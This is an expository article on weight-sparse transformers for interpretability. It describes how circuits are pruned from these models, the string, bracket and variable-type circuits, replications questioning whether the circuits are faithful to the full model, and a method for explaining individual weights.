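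Adding layers would increase both counts at the same rate, but the scaling experiments varied width and kept depth constant, so they don't show whether deeper models stay as interpretable. Gao and colleagues also suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, which would reduce computation in a way that GPUs handle well.

### Attempts at cheaper sparse training in 2026

Most recent work on sparse training aims to save money or memory, and its methods don't necessarily yield models that are easier to understand. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) combined 2:4 weight sparsity with sparse activations in the MLP blocks and made pretraining 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, with the same scores on its quality benchmarks. But 2:4 sparsity leaves up to half the weights nonzero, so a neuron in a model of width 2,048 can still take input from 1,024 channels.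 The recipe also ends with ordinary dense training.

The GPU routines in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) handle irregular zeros efficiently in both training and inference. But these zeros are in the activations, and the weights can all be nonzero. The routines would need adapting before they could help with the sparse weight matrices that top-k produces.

Dynamic sparse training comes closer to what Gao and colleagues need. It keeps only a subset of the weights from the start of training to the end, but allows the subset to change. In principle, this avoids the dense start and much of the memory use. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) notes that researchers have used the approach in computer vision and reinforcement learning but have hardly explored it for large language models, and tries to scale it up to them. *BARTER* (2026) aims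 for a version that runs on standard dense GPU routines. However, efficiency research usually uses milder sparsity than interpretability seems to require. With 90% of the weights at zero, a neuron in a model of width 2,048 still reads about 205 channels.

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the original method's main results outside OpenAI, though he questions whether the circuits match what the models compute. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) describe the models he trained on simple stories as having a sparse core and a dense output layer.

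As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a substantially larger weight-sparse language model built for interpretability, and Barez and colleagues still list the size limit and the extra computation as open problems. OpenAI proposes either making such training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues use the second approach on pretrained transformers in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), partly to avoid the computation needed to train a sparse model.

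## Circuits found in weight-sparse transformers

Sparse training is only useful for interpretability if people can find and understand the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, searched their models for the smallest circuit that could perform each one, and analysed three of the circuits by hand.

### The tasks

Each task gives a model the start of some Python code and two possible next tokens, only one of which is correct. The prompts come in pairs with different correct answers. In the string-closing task, for example, the two prompts differ only in whether the string opens with a single or a double quotation mark. The table shows eight of the tasks.

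| Task | What decides the answer | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Which quotation mark opened it | `')` or `")` |
| Close a list | Whether the list is nested inside another | One closing bracket or two |
| Use a variable | Whether it holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Open a file | The file's name | `r` (read) or `w` (write) |
| Continue a function's arguments | Whether earlier arguments have default values | `=None` or `):` |
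| Continue a loop's first line | Whether the loop is a "for" or a "while" loop | `in` or `:` |
| Choose what to loop over | Whether the loop has one or two variables | `range` or `enumerate` |
| Continue a function definition | Whether it begins with "lambda" or "def" | `:` or `(` |

The two-choice format limits what a circuit has to compute. In the first task, both answers close the string, so the circuit has to determine which quotation mark to use but doesn't have to determine whether the string should end there.

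### How the pruning algorithm works

A model with n nodes has 2ⁿ possible sets of nodes, far too many to try one by one. The pruning algorithm instead learns which nodes to keep by gradient descent, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each node i has a mask parameter τ_i between −1 and 1, which determines an on-off mask:

m_i = 1 if τ_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The algorithm then replaces the node's activation a_i with

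m_i a_i + (1 − m_i) μ_i

where μ_i is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. A node with a mask of 1 works normally, and a node with a mask of 0 is mean-ablated. The same mask applies to every token of every prompt, so the search produces one circuit for the whole task. In a short summary of the work, Gao and colleagues list this among its strengths, because a circuit that depends on the particular input explains much less.

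The search minimizes

L_task + c Σ m_i

where L_task is the prediction error (cross-entropy) on the task, Σ m_i is the number of nodes kept, and c is the price of a node. If c is 0.0001, the value from which the researchers started tuning, removing 100 nodes is worthwhile as long as it raises the task loss by less than 0.01.

Gradient descent can't adjust τ_i through m_i directly, because m_i jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else. The algorithm therefore uses a surrogate gradient. It keeps the sharp step when it runs the model, but computes gradients as if the step were a smooth curve, the sigmoid s(τ) = 1/(1 + exp(−τ)). The slope of this curve is s(τ)(1 − s(τ)), which is 0.25 at τ = 0 and still about 0.20 at τ = −1 or 1. A node that is switched off therefore still gets a gradient, so the search can switch it back on if the circuit needs it.

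After this training, the researchers look for the smallest number of nodes with which the circuit reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. That corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86), whereas guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69.

Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to reduce the loss, because pruned circuits are often badly calibrated. For example, if the correct token's score is 1 higher than the other's, the loss is 0.31, which is above the target. Doubling all the scores lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing which token the circuit prefers. They are unsure whether this correction is justified in general.

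The search is sensitive to its settings, including c. The researchers tuned them separately for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time, and the results usually started out poor and improved greatly. The final circuits were much smaller than those from a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. A pruning method based on the smoothed L0 did not beat the learned masks.

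Activation patching, a common alternative to mean ablation, replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt of the pair. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching a node that encodes the name changes nothing. The search can then discard the node, even though the model needs the name to find the right variable. Mean ablation removes the name, so the search has to keep the node. In early trials, patching made it easier to get good scores, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

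### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of edges. They average the sizes across tasks with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 370.

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss, and varied the target loss on the tasks. At any target, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The researchers could make circuits as accurate as they wanted by keeping more edges.

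The two models predict text equally well, so the difference in circuit size is not due to the sparse model being worse at prediction. But each circuit is only the smallest that the search found, and either model may contain a smaller one. Counting edges also favours sparse models, because in a dense model almost every pair of kept nodes that the architecture allows to connect has an edge. Counting nodes could give a different result.

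To test whether the circuits were necessary, the researchers reversed the ablation: they mean-ablated the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed. Ablating larger circuits did slightly more damage, as one would expect if they include more of what the model uses.

This rules out a complete backup in the rest of the model. It does not show that the circuit's nodes work only on this task, or that they work the same way when the rest of the model is running. Drori's replication gives reason to doubt the latter.

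### The balance between capability and interpretability

The scaling experiments compared each model's pretraining loss with the average size of its circuits, which ranged from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less well.

Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The average neuron then has fewer connections, which should make circuits simpler. There are also more possible positions for each connection. If one weight in 8 is nonzero, specifying the position of a nonzero weight takes about 3 bits, and if one in 128 is nonzero, it takes about 7. A wider model can therefore store more information in the pattern of its connections.

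The researchers call the best available combinations of low loss and small circuits the *capability-interpretability frontier*. Changing the number of nonzero weights moves a model along the frontier, and increasing the total number of weights moves the frontier itself. This is the most encouraging result for building larger interpretable models, though it comes with the steep rise in computation described in the previous section.

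Results were less consistent on a different measure of interpretability. A node is easier to explain when its exact strength of activation doesn't matter, only whether it is on or off. The researchers therefore forced every node in each circuit to take one of two values and measured the loss again. The loss rose from the target of 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model, so the strength of many activations mattered.

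The results were noisy, but wider models were generally less affected by this restriction, consistent with their smaller circuits. Models with more nonzero weights were also less affected, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size, possibly because a neuron with very few connections must carry more information in each activation. The sparsest model is therefore not necessarily the easiest to understand in every respect.

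### Closing a string

Small circuits can still be incomprehensible, so Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, spending about one researcher's working day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The work included removing nodes that the search had failed to discard and changing activations to check what each remaining node did.

The clearest circuit closes strings. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, which makes it far smaller than the average circuit in the scaling experiments. Suppose the code so far is `print("Circuit sparsity` and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. As OpenAI describes it, the circuit works in four steps:

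1. The token embeddings represent an opening double quote, `("`, in one residual channel and an opening single quote, `('`, in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP convert these into two new signals. One is a *quote detector*, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other is a *quote-type classifier*, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
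4. The output layer turns the copied type into the matching closing quote.

In the second step, one neuron responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes. In simplified form, if their activations are d and s, the detector is d + s and the classifier is d − s. A double quote (d = 1, s = 0) sets both to 1. A single quote (d = 0, s = 1) sets the detector to 1 and the classifier to −1. Other tokens set both to 0.

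To illustrate the third step, suppose the opening quote's match score is 8 and 19 other tokens each score 0. The quote gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 19), or 99.4%, of the attention, so the words inside the string hardly affect the head's output, which is about 0.99 for a double quote and −0.99 for a single one.

The query seems to be the same positive number every time, which makes sense because the last token only needs to attend to a quote of any kind. In a test across all the pretraining data, fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when the query was set to zero. A constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect, but about 18% depends on something else.

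Gao and colleagues also checked whether the nodes had the same meaning in ordinary code. The channel the attention head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They chose this channel as a particularly clean example, and not all the circuit's nodes were as monosemantic.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. To understand these components completely, someone would also have to explain the other 32. But 41 edges are few enough to inspect one by one, and the researchers are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without the task's prompts.

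### Counting brackets

The second circuit is for a task in which the model must close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat, or with two if it is nested inside another list. The researchers found this circuit in a different model, which has attention sinks. OpenAI has published that model's weights as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

The circuit works by averaging and then applying a threshold. Each opening bracket activates three residual channels, which one value channel of an attention head in layer 2 adds up. The head's query is close to zero, so all tokens get the same score and the head simply averages the value channel over everything so far. It writes the result to a residual channel that represents nesting depth. If the value channel is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for every other token, the result is

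average = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

In a text of ten tokens, this is 0.1 for one opening bracket and 0.2 for two.

A head in layer 4 then turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the average as its query, so a higher average raises its match scores, and it has a strong attention sink that absorbs its attention unless the scores are high enough. To see how this makes a threshold, suppose that every token's score is 80 times the average and that the sink is 14. With ten tokens and one opening bracket, each token scores 8, and the share of attention that goes to tokens is

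10e⁸/(10e⁸ + e¹⁴) ≈ 2%

With two opening brackets, each token scores 16 and the share is about 99%. The head therefore writes almost nothing for a flat list and a strong signal for a nested one, and that signal makes the model output two closing brackets.

An average of opening brackets is only a rough guide to nesting depth. It depends on the length of the text, and Gao and colleagues do not describe any step that subtracts closed brackets. Either weakness might be used to fool the model.

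### Two attacks that the circuit predicted

The first attack adds an opening bracket unrelated to the list. When Gao and colleagues put one in a comment on the line before a flat list, the model incorrectly closed the list with two brackets. The second attack makes a nested list very long, which lowers the average, and the model closes the list with one bracket instead of two. The table works through both attacks with the made-up numbers from the threshold example.

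| Text | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Attention not absorbed by the sink | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 2% | One (correct) |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 99% | Two (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with a bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 86% | Two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 5% | One (wrong) |

The long nested list has the same average as the short flat list, so the second head can hardly tell them apart. The paper calls this *context dilution*. In tests of the full, unpruned model on lists of up to about 70 numbers, both the depth signal and the probability of the correct answer fell as the lists grew longer, until the model chose the wrong answer.

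These attacks are stronger evidence than the ablation tests in one respect, because they confirmed predictions about particular mistakes the whole model would make on new kinds of prompts. Ablation shows that a circuit can do the task on the kind of prompts used to find it. A small model might well fail on long lists for other reasons, and the signal and the probability falling together does not prove that one caused the other. But the explanation also predicted the opposite mistake when a stray bracket came first, which a general difficulty with long lists would not explain.

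Gao and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that the long-list attack also works on dense models of similar capability, so the weakness is not specific to sparse training. The dense models may use a similar average, but the shared mistake does not show that they have the same circuit, because other methods of counting could also become less reliable as a list grows.

### How much clean-up the bracket circuit needed

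The short explanation of bracket counting omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP that were also in the pruned circuit. Gao and colleagues judged these redundant, removed them by hand, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate.

The parts in layer 3 write to the same depth channel as the head in layer 2, and the two contributions rise and fall together. The researchers concluded that layer 3 mainly amplifies the signal. The last MLP seems to adjust the strength of the final answer in a similar way.

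Rescaling can hide superposition. If a removed part carries some of the same signal as the remaining part, plus other information, scaling up the remaining part may be enough for this task while concealing that other information. The researchers therefore tested both parts on ordinary code. They replaced each part's output with a simple linear function and compared the damage with that from setting the output to zero.

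| Part removed | Loss increase per token when set to zero | Loss increase per token with linear replacement | Share of the effect left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's contribution to the depth channel | 0.004 | 0.0007 | about 18% |
| Last MLP's output | 0.000269 | 0.000058 | about 22% |

These parts are therefore mostly redundant, as the researchers argued, but not entirely. The clean explanation is a good approximation of the circuit the search found, but it leaves out some of the computation the model does on ordinary text.

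### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. The code first defines the variable with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When the variable appears again several lines later, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

When `current` appears the second time, the model needs to find the token that shows its type, which is `set()` or `""`. But that token does not itself contain the variable's name, so another head first has to attach the name to it:

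1. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` from the start of the assignment into the `set()` or `""` token that follows.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The earlier token now has a matching key, so the head finds it and copies the type to the last position.

The mechanism is much like labelling a box with a variable's name and looking for that label later. It would be useful for code with several variables, because the label shows which type belongs to which name.

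The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the other two. Gao and colleagues say they believe the model works this way, while they are "reasonably confident" about bracket counting and "confident" about closing strings. They also studied the version of the task in which the variable always has the same name. The other version, which varies the name, would better test whether the model matches names. OpenAI describes its explanations of more complicated circuits as partial but still able to predict the model's behaviour.

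### Finding circuits without a task

The researchers found all three circuits by starting with a task they had chosen. To understand a whole model, people would also need to find circuits for behaviours they had not thought to test. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse weights will make this possible by letting people work out what individual nodes represent, then follow their edges to see how they fit together. This should be easier if the nodes have few edges, so the researchers counted the edges in each circuit.

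| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without the task's prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts removed by hand | It would probably be difficult |

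The counts show how quickly the problem grows. Even for a behaviour as simple as bracket counting, someone starting from the weights would have to work through 1,500 edges without knowing in advance which parts were redundant. In more complex circuits, concepts are also often spread over several nodes that have other functions too, though much less so than in dense models.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons for this remaining overlap. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be the best solution for the model, in which case further training would not remove it. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while SAEs often have millions of features. If width is the problem, larger sparse models should have cleaner nodes.

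Even then, the circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models would probably be too large to study by hand, and the researchers expect to need automated help. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have since built an automated method meant to explain individual weights without choosing a task first.

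## Whether the extracted circuits match what the model computes

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. Gao and colleagues' search favours circuits with low loss and few nodes, and neither criterion requires a node to behave the same way in the circuit as in the full model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated their experiments on a different kind of text and compared the circuits with the models they came from.

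### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories.

| Model | Residual channels | Share of weights nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 128 | All | 1.4 million |
| Sparse | 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| Sparse | 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| Sparse | 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

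His training method closely followed the original. He trained the sparse models together with bridges to a dense model, but never used the bridges and expects they made no difference. The models have different numbers of nonzero weights, so comparisons between them are rough. His faithfulness tests avoid this problem because each compares a circuit with the model it was extracted from.

He wrote three tasks:

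- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should continue with "he".
- **Indirect objects.** After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", it should continue with "her". The pronoun has to match the first name, not the second.
- **Question marks.** The model has to end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Drori used only sentences that the dense model already completed correctly with high confidence.

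On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Gao and colleagues counted edges, which favours sparse models. Drori counted nodes, so his results support the original finding on a stricter count, though less consistently.

The circuits also looked easy to understand. In one circuit for indirect objects, value channels respond to male or female names, and an attention head attends mostly to the beginning of the sentence. The head's output therefore depends mostly on the gender of the first name rather than the second. If the first name is female, a node that the head writes to makes "him" less likely.

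Drori used zero ablation instead of the original method's mean ablation because it gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison. A commenter on his post was surprised and reported generally finding the opposite. Drori's evidence of unfaithfulness comes from circuits found with zero ablation, so it does not directly test the circuits OpenAI published.

### Circuits that behave unlike their models

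Drori first changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, "when rita went to the woods," had to continue with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the required word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size therefore helps to distinguish a real behaviour from an invented one, but the circuit for the invented behaviour was still very small.

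This can happen because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. A model with 20,000 nodes contains about 4 × 10⁹⁶ different sets of 30 nodes, and the search uses the task's answers to choose among them. Masks chosen this way can even perform tasks in random, untrained networks, as Béna and Goodman warned, and Drori cites examples from vision tasks. This is a stronger result than the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that random networks contain small subnetworks that reach good accuracy *after* training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how other methods, including SAEs, can also give plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

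The nonsense circuit is a milder case than a random network because it can use the model's real ability to tell male names from female ones. Only the link from gender to the output word has to be new.

Drori next examined an attention head in the second layer of one sparse model. The head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit uses this head, but the search had removed all its query and key channels, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words. If a value channel is 1 for the name and 0 for seven other tokens, a head that gives the name 95% of its attention outputs 0.95, while one with uniform attention outputs 0.125. The second signal is weaker, but it still depends only on the name. Studying the circuit alone would therefore not reveal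 that the head in the full model finds the name by attending to it.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. Drori gives three examples:

| Task | Activation in the circuit | Activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Negative for female names | Positive for male names |
| Indirect objects | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
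| Question marks | Negative for questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, does not show whether the sentence is a question |

The first example may be the least serious. If the node is near zero for the other gender in both the circuit and the full model, it is higher for male names than for female names in both, and only its baseline differs. In the other two examples, the node cannot have the same function in the full model as in the circuit.

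The last test used prompts slightly different from those in the search. Drori searched for indirect-object circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the same answer on such prompts.

| Prompt | Correct pronoun | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
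| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

The full model, with 3,072 channels, gave the correct pronoun a probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. It therefore could not have relied mainly on rule 2, which always fails when the genders match. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they followed rule 2. Runs that differed only in their random seed also produced circuits that followed different rules.

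The full model may still contain a weak version of rule 2. For example, if each rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the pronoun it favours, amounts of 1.77 for rule 1 and 0.32 for rule 2 would reproduce both of the model's results, because log-odds of 1.77 + 0.32 give 89% and 1.77 − 0.32 give 81%. The search could then isolate the weaker rule and strengthen it, producing a circuit that is a real part of the model but predicts the model's behaviour very inaccurately.

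### How normalization lets a few nodes stand in for many

Normalization is one way to strengthen a weak signal. It divides the residual vector by its size, and removing nodes usually shrinks the vector, so normalization amplifies whatever is left.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.2 to the first of four residual channels, and other nodes write to the other three. The model divides the four-channel vector by its root mean square. The correct token's score then exceeds the other token's by three times the normalized value in the first channel.

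| | Vector | Divided by | First channel afterwards | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (2, 4, −4, 2) | 3.16 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Circuit with one of the ten nodes | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 2.00 | 99.8% |
| Same circuit, divisor frozen | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 3.16 | 0.06 | 55% |

The circuit contains a tenth of the original signal but makes more confident predictions than the full model, because everything else in the vector has been removed. Freezing the divisor at its full-model value removes this advantage, and the circuit then matches the full model only with all ten nodes.

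Drori found that the vector entering the last normalization was smaller in the pruned models, so the normalization divided it by a smaller number and amplified it more than in the full model. He then ran the full model on each batch of text, recorded its normalization divisors and used them in the circuit. With these divisors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so ordinary pruning had been relying on the extra amplification.

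Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the indirect-object task, it improved the results for same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worsened them in the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 seeds, so one good or bad choice of settings could have affected all 100 runs. Freezing also doesn't help the search find the right rule, because both rules still fit the opposite-gender prompts.

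The problem remains with mean ablation. Zhang used it to find circuits in image classifiers and then froze the divisors. The circuits' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in a dense model, 19.2 in a model with 70% of its weights removed, and 11.3 in one with 90% removed. Because the effect differs between models, it can also distort comparisons of their circuit sizes.

### OpenAI's defence of mean ablation

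Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. As a stricter standard they point to causal scrubbing, a test introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It treats an explanation of a model as a claim about which activations one can exchange without changing the model's behaviour. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the test has two conditions:

1. If the explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, exchanging them must not affect performance. For example, one should be able to take the quote-type signal from one double-quoted string and insert it into another.
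2. If the explanation calls a node irrelevant, any value that the node takes on ordinary text must be an acceptable replacement.

OpenAI's circuits meet the first condition only on some tasks, because the exact strength of an activation often matters. Mean ablation is only a weak test of the second condition.

Mean ablation can be a weak test. Suppose that 100 nodes outside a circuit each write either 0.1 or −0.1 to a channel, with equal probability. Mean ablation replaces their combined contribution with zero. If each node's value were instead drawn independently from its values on ordinary text, the contributions would typically add up to around 1 or −1. A circuit with a signal of 0.5 in that channel would therefore pass under mean ablation but often fail under independent draws. This strictness can be a disadvantage, because independent draws create combinations of activations that never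 occur together in the real model. Drori thinks that methods like causal scrubbing are on the right track but may be too strict.

Redwood Research has three objections to mean ablation, and Gao and colleagues answer each of them:

- **It can produce activations that the model never normally has.** They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that unusual activations should do harm much more often than they help.
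- **It can change performance unpredictably.** In their view, this adds noise and probably makes models look less interpretable, not more.
- **It can remove variation that the model needs.** They consider this less likely because performance collapses when they ablate the circuit itself.

The first two replies are reasonable for a set of nodes chosen without regard to performance, but the pruning search selects sets whose removal leaves the loss low. Even if unusual activations help only very rarely, a search over an enormous number of sets can find those rare cases. The necessity test does not rule this out either, because a circuit that follows the wrong rule can contain nodes that detect names, and the full model would also fail without those nodes.

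The attention pattern might also have been missing under mean ablation. If every token's key is set to the same average value, every token gets the same match score, and attention is uniform, as it is under zero ablation.

The circuits for closing strings and counting brackets have better support, because OpenAI's researchers also checked their explanations against the full model. But the sixteenfold difference in circuit size comes from automated searches over all 20 tasks, and the researchers didn't check most of those circuits this way.

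### Removing only some of the other nodes

One commenter on Drori's post had seen similar failures in another method that splits a model's weights into simple components. The commenter attributed them to removing many nodes at once, which can hide important nodes whose effects cancel out, and said the search can choose exactly such sets of nodes.

For example, suppose the nodes kept in the circuit add 1 to the score of the correct answer, while two nodes outside it add 4 and −4. The model answers correctly if the total is positive.

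| Outside nodes removed | Total score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | Correct |
| Both | 1 | Correct |
| Only the node that adds −4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Correct |
| Only the node that adds 4 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Wrong |

Ordinary pruning tests only the second row, where the nodes outside the circuit look irrelevant. The commenter proposed removing random subsets of those nodes instead, or subsets that an adversary chooses to make the loss as high as possible. The adversary is a second gradient search, over masks for the outside nodes, that raises the loss while the main search lowers it. In this example, a random subset would reveal the problem a quarter of the time, while an adversary would find it directly.

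The commenter argued that this would also make it unnecessary to freeze normalization. In the four-channel example, an adversary could remove the other nine nodes that write to the first channel but leave the other channels unchanged. The circuit could then no longer benefit from an almost empty vector. The vector would be (0.2, 4, −4, 2), with a root mean square of 3.00, and the probability of the correct token would drop to 55%.

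An adversary that can choose different nodes for each input can make a good circuit look bad by exploiting random noise in the inputs. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch. Adversarial ablation still leaves part of Drori's problem unsolved, because a batch that contains only opposite-gender prompts cannot directly test what a circuit does on same-gender ones. Testing that requires prompts on which the possible rules give different answers.

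Other choices also affect how faithful a circuit appears. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each removed component with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and reports smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. If Drori is right, those improvements alone are not evidence of faithfulness, since choosing constants to reduce the loss could also lower the loss of a misleading circuit.

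A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on whether researchers remove nodes or edges. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines an often-cited circuit for a longer version of the indirect-object task. The original researchers reported that this circuit explained 87% of the difference between the scores of the two names. They had removed the attention heads outside the circuit but kept some connections between the remaining heads that the circuit did not include, so the 87% applies to a larger circuit than the one they described.

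### Repairs and remaining doubts

Among other fixes to the search, Zhang's study of image classifiers trains each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so that circuits are not rewarded for correcting the model's mistakes. To show why this matters, Zhang trained circuits to give one class's answer to images of an unrelated class, much as Drori had done with "is" and "when". In the dense model, these circuits followed the false rule on 92.9% of new images while using 19% of the nodes. When the labels were random, accuracy on new images was 52.5%, close to chance. Selecting nodes can therefore create a new rule from abilities the model already has.

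Zhang also limited the amplification caused by normalization. However, these repairs do not address the third problem Drori found, which is that circuits can generalize differently from their model. The search also did not find the same nodes each time. Two searches that used the images in the same order found circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes in either circuit were in both. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of circuits and how much they share, not which nodes they contain.

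Measuring faithfulness directly is also difficult. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when he ablated each one in the full model, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. He suspects that they mainly keep activations in their normal range, acting much like a constant, so he does not trust this measure.

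Attribution graphs, which trace how learned features contribute to a particular output, might avoid some of these problems. Drori expects them to be more faithful because their pruning does not directly minimize the loss on the output. But they may also be unfaithful when they are built from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders in a toy model with a known mechanism and finds that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gives the same output.

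Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that his results are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model could still be easier to understand than a dense one even if the algorithm describes both inaccurately. To test this, he proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for weight-sparse language models as of early October 2026.

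More faithful circuits may be less readable. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have been a better choice than zero ablation, but it would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she", ten times as many as zero ablation did.

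## Whether single weights can be explained

Drori's misleading circuits came from a search that switches off most of a model at once and keeps whatever set of nodes does well on a chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead remove one nonzero weight, leave the rest of the model intact, and look for where in ordinary text the change matters. Their method doesn't require choosing a task first, and a weight that takes part in several circuits gets a single description that has to cover all of them.

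They applied this to four models: the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small pretrained dense model. They sampled nonzero weights only from the MLP blocks, so their rates do not cover attention. They tested the Python model on CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, because OpenAI has not released the model's training data.

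### From a weight to a test in code

The method describes each weight by a short piece of code, which another language model writes:

1. Run the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero. At every token, measure the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions.
2. Collect the most affected tokens, up to 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on each side.
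3. Ask a language model (usually Gemini 3 Flash) for a Python function that returns true or false at each position and picks out the affected ones. Get 100 candidates.
4. For each candidate, run the original model again with the weight active only where the function returns true. Then do the reverse, with the weight active only where it returns false.
5. Keep the candidate with the best score.

Let CE₀ be the normal model's average prediction error and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. For a test f, let CE_f be the error when the weight is active only where f is true, and CE_¬f the error when it is active only where f is false. Then

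recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A good test has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A test's coverage is the share of all tokens on which it is true. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best test scores at least 0.75 and has a coverage of no more than half.

The table shows three of their examples.

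| Model | The test is true when the token is | ΔCE | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | "import" or "from" | 0.00042 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Drori's dense model | A comma or another listed token | 0.000061 | 96% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Pythia-70m | A punctuation mark such as a comma or a brace | 0.000033 | 79% | 19% | 0.79 |

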